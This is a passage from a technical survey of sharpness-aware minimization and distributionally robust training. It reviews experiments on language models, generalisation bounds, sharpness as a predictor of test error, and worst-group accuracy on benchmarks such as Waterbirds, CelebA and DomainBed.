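|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 3.57 | 3.59 | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| 42.5 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
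| 117.9 million | 3.28 | 3.29 | 3.27 | 3.25 |
| 1,208 million | 3.08 | failed | failed | 3.05 |

The failed runs broke down numerically. Increasing $\rho$ gradually at the start of training fixed them, but SAM then only matched AdamW, at 3.08. SAM's best $\rho$ was typically the smallest that Singh and colleagues tried, and larger values quickly made the loss worse.

Their explanation starts from the gradient of SAM's penalty, which is $\rho$ times the Hessian multiplied by a unit vector along the loss gradient. The Hessian of a classifier's loss has two parts:

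$$H=\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top A_iJ_i+\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k (p_{ik}-y_{ik})\,\nabla^2 f_k(w,x_i).$$

Here $f_k$ is the network's output for class $k$, $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the outputs for example $i$, $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The matrix $A_i=\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs.

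SAM can reduce the left-hand part without making the network's function any simpler. With two classes, $A_i$ becomes $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. A network can therefore lower this part of the curvature by becoming more confident, whether or not its answers are right. The right-hand part shrinks when the predictions improve or the network's outputs curve less as the weights change, and both are more desirable than greater confidence alone.

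Singh and colleagues measured how much each part contributed to the penalty's gradient during training. In vision transformers, the two contributions soon became comparable. In language models, nearly all of the gradient came from the part that confidence can lower. The two contributions also tended to point in opposite directions, so reducing one kind of curvature tended to increase the other.

Functional-SAM removes the unwanted part by computing the Jacobian at the perturbed weights but keeping the prediction errors $p_{ik}-y_{ik}$ from the original weights. J-SAM, the hybrid that kept nearly all of SAM's benefit under label noise, does the same, except that in Functional-SAM the whole batch shares one perturbation. A preconditioned version of Functional-SAM gives the perturbation the same weight-by-weight rescaling that AdamW applies to its steps. On a model with 2 million weights, AdamW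 reached a loss of 3.90, SAM 3.91, Functional-SAM 3.88 and the preconditioned version 3.86. Different random seeds changed the loss only in about the fourth decimal place, so these differences are not noise.

These differences are at equal numbers of steps, however, and Functional-SAM takes two gradients per step. A second set of runs indicates roughly what AdamW could do with the extra computation. In these, Singh and colleagues trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight. For the model with 117.9 million weights, that is roughly 1.8 times as many tokens as before, and AdamW's loss fell from 3.28 to 3.12. This improvement of 0.16 is about five times what preconditioned Functional-SAM gained in the table. The comparison is rough because the runs probably differ in other settings too. The model with 42.5 million weights reached 3.45 with AdamW in both sets, although it got about a third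 fewer tokens in the second. Still, the results suggest that when fresh text is available, training on more of it is usually a better use of the computation.

Another reason to expect little from SAM in these experiments is that the model never saw the same batch twice. The loss on each new batch was therefore an unbiased estimate of the population loss, which left almost no gap between training and test loss for a flatter minimum to close. Any gain must come from lowering the loss faster or further, which is not the benefit that motivated SAM. Singh and colleagues expect larger gains on noisier text and on text repeated during training, but they did not test this.

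### The bound that motivates SAM

The argument that flatness explains SAM's gains on images starts from a theorem that bounds the population loss by the highest training loss near the weights, plus a term for the size of the model. SAM lowers that highest loss. Flatter models should then have lower test error in general, and SAM's gains should come from the flatness it produces.

The theorem, from Foret and colleagues, holds with probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set:

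$$L_P(w)\le\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon)+\sqrt{\frac{k\log\!\left(1+c\,\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\rho^2}\right)+4\log\frac n\delta+\dots}{n-1}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of weights, $c$ is very close to 1 for a large network, and the dots stand for smaller terms. The proof goes as follows.

1. Before seeing the data, fix a Gaussian distribution over weight settings, centred on zero.
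2. After training, take a narrow Gaussian centred on the learned weights $w$, whose random perturbations have a length of about $\rho$.
3. A standard result, the PAC-Bayesian theorem, limits how far the average population loss over the narrow Gaussian can exceed its average training loss. The limit grows with the KL divergence between the two Gaussians, which is about $\tfrac12k\log(1+\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho^2)$.
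4. Nearly all the random perturbations are shorter than $\rho$, so their average training loss is at most the highest loss within that distance, apart from a small correction.
5. Assume that random noise in the weights does not lower the population loss on average. The population loss at $w$ itself is then no higher than the average in step 3.

The ratio $\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho^2$ enters the bound through the KL divergence between the narrow Gaussian and the broad one. When the norm of the weights is large compared with the perturbation, this divergence is larger and the bound is looser. The term depends only on the size of $\rho$ relative to the weights, so multiplying both by 10 leaves it unchanged.

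For real networks the bound excludes nothing. Suppose that the earlier network, with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images, has a weight vector of length 10, and that $\rho=0.05$. The ratio is 40,000, its logarithm about 10.6, and the square root about 19. The proof assumes that the loss never exceeds 1, so a bound of 19 always holds. To bring the term below 1, $\rho$ would have to be more than five times the length of the weight vector, and a perturbation of that size could cancel every weight in the network.

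The bound also cannot help to choose $\rho$. In the example, doubling $\rho$ lowers the square root by about 1.3, while the highest nearby loss can rise by at most 1, so the bound would always be lower at the larger radius. In practice, too large a radius ruins training. Foret and colleagues treat the theorem as motivation and replace the square root with an ordinary penalty on large weights, because the exact form of the square root depends on the details of the proof.

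The bound also does not fully match the algorithm. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* that the bound covers only perturbations in an average direction, not the ascent direction that SAM uses. Strictly, it also covers the exact worst case, because a maximum is never lower than an average. But SAM takes a single ascent step, and the loss there can be lower than the true maximum. The theorem also concerns the loss on the full training set, whereas SAM works best when it perturbs the weights separately for each small group of examples, and the bound is looser in that case.

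Even a tight bound would not show that flatter models generalise better, because two models can have the same error and very different upper limits on it. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity that appears in many such bounds, typically ranks models in the wrong order in practice. Experiments are needed to show whether sharpness ranks them correctly.

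### Sharpness as a predictor of test error

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. They used adaptive sharpness, the kind that ASAM minimises, so the rescaling objection does not apply. In their main measure, each weight could change by at most 0.2% of its own size (0.05% for the language models), and they searched in 20 steps for the worst change for groups of 256 examples. They computed the measure with and without normalising the outputs.

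They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. A pair of models agrees if the sharper one also has the higher test error, and $\tau$ is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if sharpness ranks the models in the same order as test error and −1 if it ranks them in reverse.

| Models | What varied | Does sharpness predict test error? |
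|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight penalty, dropout and similar settings | $\tau$ near zero or negative |
| CLIP, an image-and-text model, and 71 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, epochs, augmentation and other settings | It does not identify the most accurate models |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | Random seed only | $\tau$ no higher than 0.04 |
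| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM's $\rho$, augmentation, mixup | Strongly within groups; 0.30 or −0.36 overall |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | Not even within groups; −0.68 in one version |

The BERT result is weak evidence, since all these models had nearly the same test error on MNLI, which left little variation to predict. The ImageNet transformers are a harder test, with errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. Sharpness separated the models trained with dropout from those without it, but this division had little to do with test error.

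A possible objection is that these models had not reached zero training loss, and that the sharpness of such models mostly reflects the length of the gradient rather than the curvature. To address this, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 networks of each type on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. Neither hypothesis held under any of the 12 definitions of sharpness they tried.

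The ResNet row contains both a good correlation and a bad one because the groups differ. Suppose two networks trained without mixup have sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 5% and 6%, and two trained with it have sharpness 3 and 4 and errors of 3% and 4%. Within each group, the flatter network has the lower test error. Across all four networks, sharpness and test error rank two pairs in the same order and four in the opposite order, so $\tau$ is −0.33.

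The correlation within groups is closer to what SAM does, which is to lower the sharpness of a given recipe. It gives some support to the flatness explanation in residual networks. But vision transformers showed no such correlation, and they gained most from SAM on ImageNet. This is awkward for the flatness explanation, although the two experiments used different datasets and sizes of transformer.

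Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate, with larger rates leading to flatter solutions in both types of network. Flatness therefore looks like a good predictor of generalisation when a large learning rate helps, as it does for residual networks trained from scratch, but when a large rate does harm, as it can in fine-tuning, the flatter solutions generalise worse.

A simple model suggests that no single definition of sharpness can work for all data. In a diagonal linear network, each coefficient of a linear model is a product of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, at an exact fit and with suitable scaling, average sharpness over random directions is the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, while sharpness in the worst direction is the largest $|\beta_i|$. The coefficients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) have sums of 1 and 1.2, so (1, 0) is flatter by the average measure.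 Their largest values are 1 and 0.6, so (0.6, 0.6) is flatter by the worst-case measure. The average measure is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better if all of them matter a little.

The formulas assume that the inputs are uncorrelated in a sense that is impossible when there are fewer examples than inputs, which is the case of interest. The formula for the average measure was still a good approximation in simulations with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant. The right measure reached a $\tau$ of about 0.8 with the test loss. The average and worst-case measures could rank the networks in opposite orders.

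### Flat solutions that do not generalise

Wen, Li and Ma proved how SAM drifts along a valley of minima, and later examined whether the drift is what helps it generalise. Their paper *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) studies networks with two layers of weights and finds three situations, depending on the data and the architecture. In the first, flatness provably implies good generalisation. In the other two, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. Algorithms that minimise sharpness also generalise badly in one of these, but still find solutions that generalise well in the other.

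The case where the algorithms fail shows that low sharpness is not sufficient for good generalisation. Similarly, in the small example earlier, ASAM's measure favoured the exact fit (0.5, 0.5) over the correct one, (1, 0). The case where the algorithms still succeed is stronger evidence against the flatness explanation, because some other property must determine which of the flattest solutions they reach. SAM could then lower both sharpness and test error without one causing the other.

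In some large networks, too, lower sharpness does not go with better performance. Singh and colleagues measured the curvature of their language models with 23.9 million weights after training them on 20 tokens per weight.

| Method | Loss on held-out text | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | Sum of the eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
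| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

SAM's largest eigenvalue is by far the lowest of the methods compared, but its loss is the worst. The sum of the eigenvalues tracks loss better because it ranks the three SAM methods correctly, but it still puts SAM ahead of AdamW. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that SAM reduced the wrong kind of curvature, and they still think reducing the right kind is useful.

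Kaddour and colleagues found a case where the flatter of two solutions generalised less well. On a code summarisation task, weight averaging raised a graph network's score by 0.83 but left the largest eigenvalue at about 17, as in the baseline. SAM lowered the eigenvalue to 11 but raised the score by only 0.57. Combining the two gave the lowest eigenvalue, about 10, and the largest gain, 1.10. Flatness may have contributed to the combined result, but it cannot explain why averaging beat SAM.

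### Learning less from noise

If flatness isn't the whole reason SAM generalises better, something else about its update must help on clean data. The penalty on activations reproduced about half of SAM's gain under label noise, but it contributed only about one point out of eight on correct labels.

Chen and colleagues instead suggest that SAM generalises better because it stops a network from memorising irrelevant detail in the inputs. In the images they analyse, one patch contains a signal, a fixed pattern $\mu$ whose sign indicates the class, and the other patches contain random noise. A small network applies the same filters to every patch and sums the results. It can fit the training set by learning the signal or by memorising each image's noise, but only the signal helps it classify new images.

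The mechanism depends on the network's rectified units, which receive no gradient when their input is negative. Suppose a filter responds to the noise patch of one training image with a value of 0.3. The patch has 10,000 independent values with variance 1, so its length is about 100. SAM's ascent step raises the loss by moving the filter against the noise. A move of 0.01 lowers the response by 0.01 × 100 = 1, to −0.7. The unit switches off, and the gradient at the perturbed weights no longer fits the filter to this noise. If the signal has length 5, the same move changes the response to it by at most 0.05, so a filter that responds to the signal stays on and keeps learning.

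Chen and colleagues prove that SGD and SAM can both bring the training loss close to zero but generalise under different conditions. With SGD, the network does well on new images only if $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4$ exceeds a multiple of the number of values per patch. For the same $n$, the signal must therefore be twice as strong if there are sixteen times as many values. With SAM, the required strength hardly depends on the number of values. Simulations with 20 correctly labelled training examples agreed with the theory.

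The proof analyses a network trained first with SAM and then with SGD. SAM's benefit in this model therefore comes from what the network avoids learning early on, not from the flatness of the final minimum. Chen and colleagues also argue that explanations based on the Hessian don't suit networks with rectified units, whose loss has kinks where units switch on or off. Their own explanation, though, assumes that useful and useless features occupy separate patches, which they don't in photographs. The effect also needs a $\rho$ large enough to switch off the noise but not the signal.

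Another possible explanation is that SAM restrains overconfidence. Tan and colleagues prove that, for 1-SAM and under a condition on the curvature, the perturbation multiplies the probability of the correct label by at most $e^{-\rho g/2}$, where $g$ is the length of the example's gradient. With $\rho=0.2$ and $g=1$, an example with a probability of 0.95 has at most 0.86 at the perturbed weights, so it influences training as if the model were less sure of it. They show that this acts like the reward for less certain predictions that other training methods add explicitly.

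Tan and colleagues sorted predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the average gap was 9.72 points with AdamW and 1.76 with SAM. Rescaling the outputs after training, a standard correction that takes little compute, reduced the AdamW gap to 3.66, which is still larger than SAM's. Tan and colleagues claim only that SAM makes confidence more reliable. Part of the gain in accuracy could have the same source, but they did not separate the two effects.

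Their result seems to conflict with the account of language models, in which SAM can lower curvature by making the network *more* confident. Both may be right, since the settings differ. Measuring the confidence of language models trained with SAM would be a direct test.

### Replies in defence of flatness

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) acknowledges that sharp minima can generalise well but treats the known examples as artificial. It argues that sharpness and test error correlate strongly in practice, citing the success of SAM and ASAM, the study of complexity measures by Jiang and colleagues, and its own experiments.

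The reason for SAM's success is disputed, so that success is not independent evidence for this view. The correlations are better evidence, but two years later Andriushchenko and colleagues argued that they come from small datasets and older networks. They add that such studies mostly vary hyperparameters like the batch size and learning rate, which all change the amount of random noise in SGD, so many apparent confirmations may reflect a single trend. They accept that the correlation is real in some settings, such as residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a fixed augmentation recipe. Tan and colleagues similarly hold that flatter solutions tend to generalise better under some constraints.

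Chen and Zhou's XSAM gives more direct support to the flatness account. It searches more accurately than SAM for the direction of the highest nearby loss, and it ended at flatter minima. Its accuracy was also higher than SAM's in all nine combinations of network and dataset, by 0.15 to 1.0 points. If sharpness were irrelevant, the better search should make no difference to accuracy.

In the same paper, however, a four-step variant that moves almost directly away from the highest point it has found reached 80.41% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while ordinary SAM reached 80.65% with four steps and 80.93% with one. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, but they agree with Foret and colleagues' finding on CIFAR-10, where five ascent steps found much higher losses than one and left the test error unchanged. Getting closer to the worst case therefore helps some versions of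 SAM and not others, which would be surprising if only the height of the nearby loss mattered.

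## Performance under distribution shift and on rare groups

The gains in the previous section were measured on new data from the same source as the training data. DRO is mainly meant to protect against changes in that source, so it should do best when the mix of data shifts. SAM's derivation doesn't address such changes, but several groups have also tested SAM under distribution shift.

### Unseen domains, misleading cues and rare classes

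Some tests train a model on several kinds of data, called domains, and measure its accuracy on a kind it has never seen. The standard benchmark is DomainBed, a collection of image datasets. One of them, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes of object. A model trains on three of these styles, and its score is its accuracy on the fourth, averaged over the four choices of test style.

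Other tests include every group in training but make some groups rare, so that a misleading cue works for the rest. Each group is one combination of label and cue, and the score is worst-group accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and most waterbirds are on water, so a model can get most answers right by looking at the background. In the CelebA portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

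Long-tailed CIFAR tests performance on rare classes. It removes training images so that class sizes fall exponentially, and the imbalance factor is the ratio of the largest class size to the smallest. With a factor of 100, the most common class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images and the rarest has 50. The test set still has the same number of images in each class.

Group DRO and RGD guard against reweightings of the training data, such as a new mix of groups or classes. An unseen style lies outside their uncertainty sets, because reweighting photographs, art and sketches cannot produce a cartoon.

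### Group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet50 on the two image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI, where the model must decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, so they are a misleading cue in other pairs. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

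| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, ERM and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. The worst group's training loss was therefore close to zero, which left group DRO almost nothing to reduce. The errors on rare groups came from the gap between training and test accuracy, which group DRO does not control. Sagawa and colleagues summarise the result by saying that group DRO did not improve on ERM, although it was 17 points better on Waterbirds.

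Strengthening the penalty on large weights, by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds and 1,000 on CelebA, left the model unable to fit every example, so the objective determined which ones it got wrong. ERM fitted the rare group poorly, and its worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7%, while group DRO kept this figure at 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. Early stopping had much the same effect. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped.

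The gap still differed between groups. In the penalised Waterbirds model, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for group size to each group's loss $L_g$:

$$\min_w\ \max_g\ \Big(L_g(w)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the allowance is 0.27 for the group of 56 images and 0.03 for the largest group, so training works harder on the small one. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA the gain was only 1.1 points.

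The first table understates what ERM can achieve, because ERM's best results on Waterbirds and CelebA came without the extra regularisation. Sagawa and colleagues also searched over penalties and stopping times for each method and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The methods included upweighting, which samples every group equally often. The figures in brackets cover only the test set's sampling error, not variation between training runs.

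| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points below ERM's. Upweighting came close to group DRO on the image datasets but failed on MultiNLI, where it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of others.

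Training with fixed group weights can give a higher worst-group loss than group DRO, even with the best possible weights. Suppose a model can reach three parameter settings, whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Group DRO picks (0.6, 0.6) because its worst-group loss is lowest. Under any fixed weights that sum to one, (0.6, 0.6) has a weighted loss of 0.6, while (0, 1) or (1, 0) has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so weighted training never picks (0.6, 0.6). Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights always exist when the loss is convex, and use a similar example to show that they may not exist otherwise.

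### Balancing the data instead

Two years later, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with a more thorough hyperparameter search in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and batch size, ran each five times, and chose the settings and stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They added CivilComments, a WILDS dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or not. Besides reweighting, they tested subsampling, which discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs.

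| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting by class | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Reweighting by group | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
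| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Tuned ERM does much better here than in the earlier study. On Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy rises from 63.7% to 85.5%, and group DRO's lead shrinks from 28 points to 1.6, which is within the error bars. On CelebA the lead shrinks from 41 points to 7. Most of group DRO's original advantage on the two image datasets therefore came from a weak baseline.

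MultiNLI is the only dataset on which group DRO clearly beats balancing. On the other three, Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the methods that use group labels, with subsampling averaging 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. They suggest that MultiNLI differs because its cue helps with only a small part of the data; about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words. Subsampling was also about seven times as fast as group DRO.

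Subsampling works well on Waterbirds even though it leaves only 224 training images, probably because the network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet. It also has an advantage over reweighting, because removing examples changes which exact fit training reaches, while reweighting them may not, as an earlier section explained.

Idrissi and colleagues illustrated this difference with a toy experiment. They gave a linear classifier one feature that always indicates the class, one that usually does and is easier to learn, and 1,200 features of pure noise. When trained with ERM, the classifier relied on the easier feature and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Subsampling made it use the reliable feature, while reweighting did so only if training stopped at the right moment.

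All these methods need group labels to choose the final model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, group DRO's score fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%, ERM's by 15.6 points to 57.9%, and subsampling's by 10.4 points to 68.4%. Without group labels in the validation set, every method did worse than ERM did with them.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes an even simpler remedy, training the network by ERM and then retraining only its last layer on a small group-balanced dataset. It argues that ERM learns to recognise the bird as well as the background, so the only fault is how the last layer weights them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that this can raise worst-group accuracy but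 leaves the model susceptible to misleading cues. The practical advantage of last-layer retraining is that it needs fewer group labels than group DRO, which requires them for all training and validation examples, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out.

### When the groups are wrong or unknown

Group DRO protects against a change in the proportions of the groups, but not against a change inside a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the mix of bird species in the smallest Waterbirds group. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. PDE, which had scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original test, dropped by about 34.7%. The paper proposes a larger uncertainty set that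 also lets each group's distribution vary. The smallest group has 56 images, so a few wrong labels can matter. The paper also repeats the test on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

Without group labels, DRO can fail on the problem it is meant to solve. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) trained classifiers on Adult, a census dataset, after making all education levels equally common, and tested them on the original proportions. Worst-group accuracy was 8.2 ± 2.2% with ERM, 2.9 ± 0.7% with DRO that did not use the groups, and 56.1 ± 3.9% with group DRO. Without groups, DRO's worst-group accuracy stayed near zero at every strength tested. However, ERM's average accuracy was 55%, which is low for a two-class problem, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap to group DRO. The paper's own method reached 61.3 ± 6.1%,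 which is not clearly better than group DRO.

### RGD on rare classes and hard tasks

RGD does not use group labels either, but its cap makes it milder than ordinary DRO. On long-tailed CIFAR, Kumar and colleagues compared it with ERM and the two uncapped tilting methods they had tested on ImageNet. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-32 in per cent.

| Dataset and imbalance factor | ERM | TERM | ABSGD | RGD |
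|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 71.75 ± 0.75 | 72.20 ± 0.18 | 72.43 ± 0.31 | 73.71 ± 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 87.64 ± 0.45 | 87.52 ± 0.07 | 87.93 ± 0.25 | 87.78 ± 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 38.35 | 39.75 ± 0.04 | 39.77 ± 0.34 | 41.47 ± 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 56.91 ± 0.41 | 57.91 ± 0.39 | 57.44 ± 0.25 | 58.49 ± 0.04 |

(The printed spread for the third ERM figure equals the mean, which must be a misprint.) RGD gains 2 to 3 points over ERM when the imbalance is severe and less when it is mild, as expected of a method that helps rare classes. But the test score is an average over all classes, so it does not show how much the rarest classes gained.

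Class-balanced loss is a stronger baseline than ERM for this problem. It uses the class counts from the labelled data to give rare classes more weight. Averaged over six imbalance factors, it reached 81.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.21% on CIFAR-100, while RGD reached 81.33% and 51.70%. With an imbalance factor of 100 or 200, class-balanced loss was nearly a point better on CIFAR-10, and RGD was more than two points better on CIFAR-100. Kumar and colleagues took the baseline figures from an earlier paper. RGD seems to do about as well as a simple correction for class size, without needing the class counts.

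It is not obvious how RGD achieves this. Making the classes count equally at an imbalance factor of 100 would require weighting some examples 100 times as heavily as others, but RGD's weights differ by a factor of at most 2.72. Perhaps it mainly speeds up the learning of rare classes, as in the early-reweighting experiments described above.

Kumar and colleagues also tried RGD in meta-learning, where a model learns to adapt to new tasks from very few examples. They used MAML, a common meta-learning method, and measured accuracy on all tasks and on the hardest tenth. On miniImageNet, a small set of photographs, RGD raised accuracy from 48.86% to 51.21% on all tasks and from 30.94% to 33.33% on the hardest tenth. On the harder, 20-character version of a handwriting test, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on average and by 2.3 points on the hardest tenth. RGD thus improved accuracy on the hardest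 tasks only slightly more than it did on average.

### DomainBed and its selection rules

DomainBed comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which compared nine algorithms under identical conditions and found that carefully tuned ERM did as well as any of them. The rule for choosing the final model strongly affects the scores. The table gives ERM's average accuracy over seven datasets.

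| Data used to choose the model | ERM's average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 |
| A training domain left out in turn | 63.8 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 |

The last rule uses information that would not be available in practice. The same method's results vary by 5 points depending on the rule, which is more than most of the gains that later papers report. Even with the first rule, a second set of ERM runs, in *SAND-mask* (2021), averages 66.6%. Later papers also use only four, five or six datasets, so their averages are comparable only if the datasets match.

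Group DRO, with each training domain as a group, does worse than ERM on DomainBed. *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) collects results for five datasets, on which group DRO averages 60.7% accuracy and ERM 63.3%. More than half of the shortfall comes from DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.3% and ERM 40.9%. DomainNet's domains range from photographs to quick doodles, and some are much harder than others. Group DRO probably gives most weight to the hardest training domain, which helps little when the test domain is different.

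### RGD on unseen domains

Kumar and colleagues added RGD to FRR, an existing method for generalising to unseen domains, and chose models using held-out images from the training domains. They used four datasets, leaving out TerraIncognita, which the five-dataset comparisons include. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and the accuracy on the worst test domain in each dataset.

| Dataset | FRR, average | FRR + RGD, average | FRR, worst domain | FRR + RGD, worst domain |
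|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 87.5 ± 0.1 | 88.2 ± 0.2 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| VLCS | 77.6 ± 0.3 | 78.6 ± 0.3 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
| OfficeHome | 69.4 ± 0.1 | 69.8 ± 0.2 | 58.4 | 56.9 |
| DomainNet | 45.1 ± 0.1 | 45.8 ± 0.0 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| All four | 69.90 | 70.60 | 55.2 | 54.9 |

The average gain of 0.7 points is small but larger than the reported spreads, and most of it came from domains other than the hardest. On OfficeHome, accuracy rose in three domains but fell from 58.4% to 56.9% in the hardest one. On VLCS and DomainNet, the hardest domain gained at most 0.2 points. PACS is an exception. Accuracy on cartoons, the hardest style for FRR, rose from 82.2% to 84.0%, though accuracy on sketches fell by 2.1 points. Worst-case training is meant to help the hard cases most, but RGD uses only the training domains, so it cannot target the worst test domain.

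RGD's gain was larger with FRR-L, a variant that keeps the last layer fixed, rising from 68.73% to 70.48%. These experiments do not show what RGD adds to plain tuned ERM, because Kumar and colleagues' DomainBed tables combine RGD only with other methods.

### SAM on shifted data

Neither Sagawa and colleagues nor Idrissi and colleagues tested SAM, so their comparisons don't show whether it helps rare groups. Most of the evidence on SAM under distribution shift comes from unseen domains. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Schapiro and Zhao (2024) trained small networks on four datasets with SAM and seven of its variants. Two of the datasets contained handwritten digits, which were rotated by 60 degrees or brightened at test time. The third contained forest plots, with the test plots at a different distance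 from water than the training plots. The fourth contained school portraits, in which the model had to classify the pupils' gender, and the test portraits were taken decades after the training portraits. The table gives percentage accuracy on the shifted data.

| Optimiser | Rotated digits | Brightened digits | Forest cover | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 25.26 ± 1.79 | 84.97 ± 4.87 | 69.75 ± 2.30 | 86.43 ± 1.25 |
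| SAM | 26.10 ± 0.90 | 93.88 ± 1.53 | 72.31 ± 1.06 | 87.77 ± 0.82 |
| FisherSAM | 27.23 ± 1.47 | 96.53 ± 0.36 | 73.09 ± 3.33 | 88.67 ± 0.68 |
| FriendlySAM | 26.80 ± 0.73 | 95.61 ± 0.96 | 73.64 ± 0.08 | 90.80 ± 1.35 |

The paper's main result is that SAM beats Adam by 4.76% on average and that the strongest variants do so by 8.01%. These relative gains equal 3.4 and 5.4 percentage points, and the larger one takes the best variant separately for each dataset. The best single variant, FriendlySAM, gains 5.1 points. Nearly two thirds of SAM's gain comes from the brightened digits, where Adam's results also vary most. On the other three datasets, SAM gains 1.6 points on average. None of the optimisers performs well on the rotated digits.

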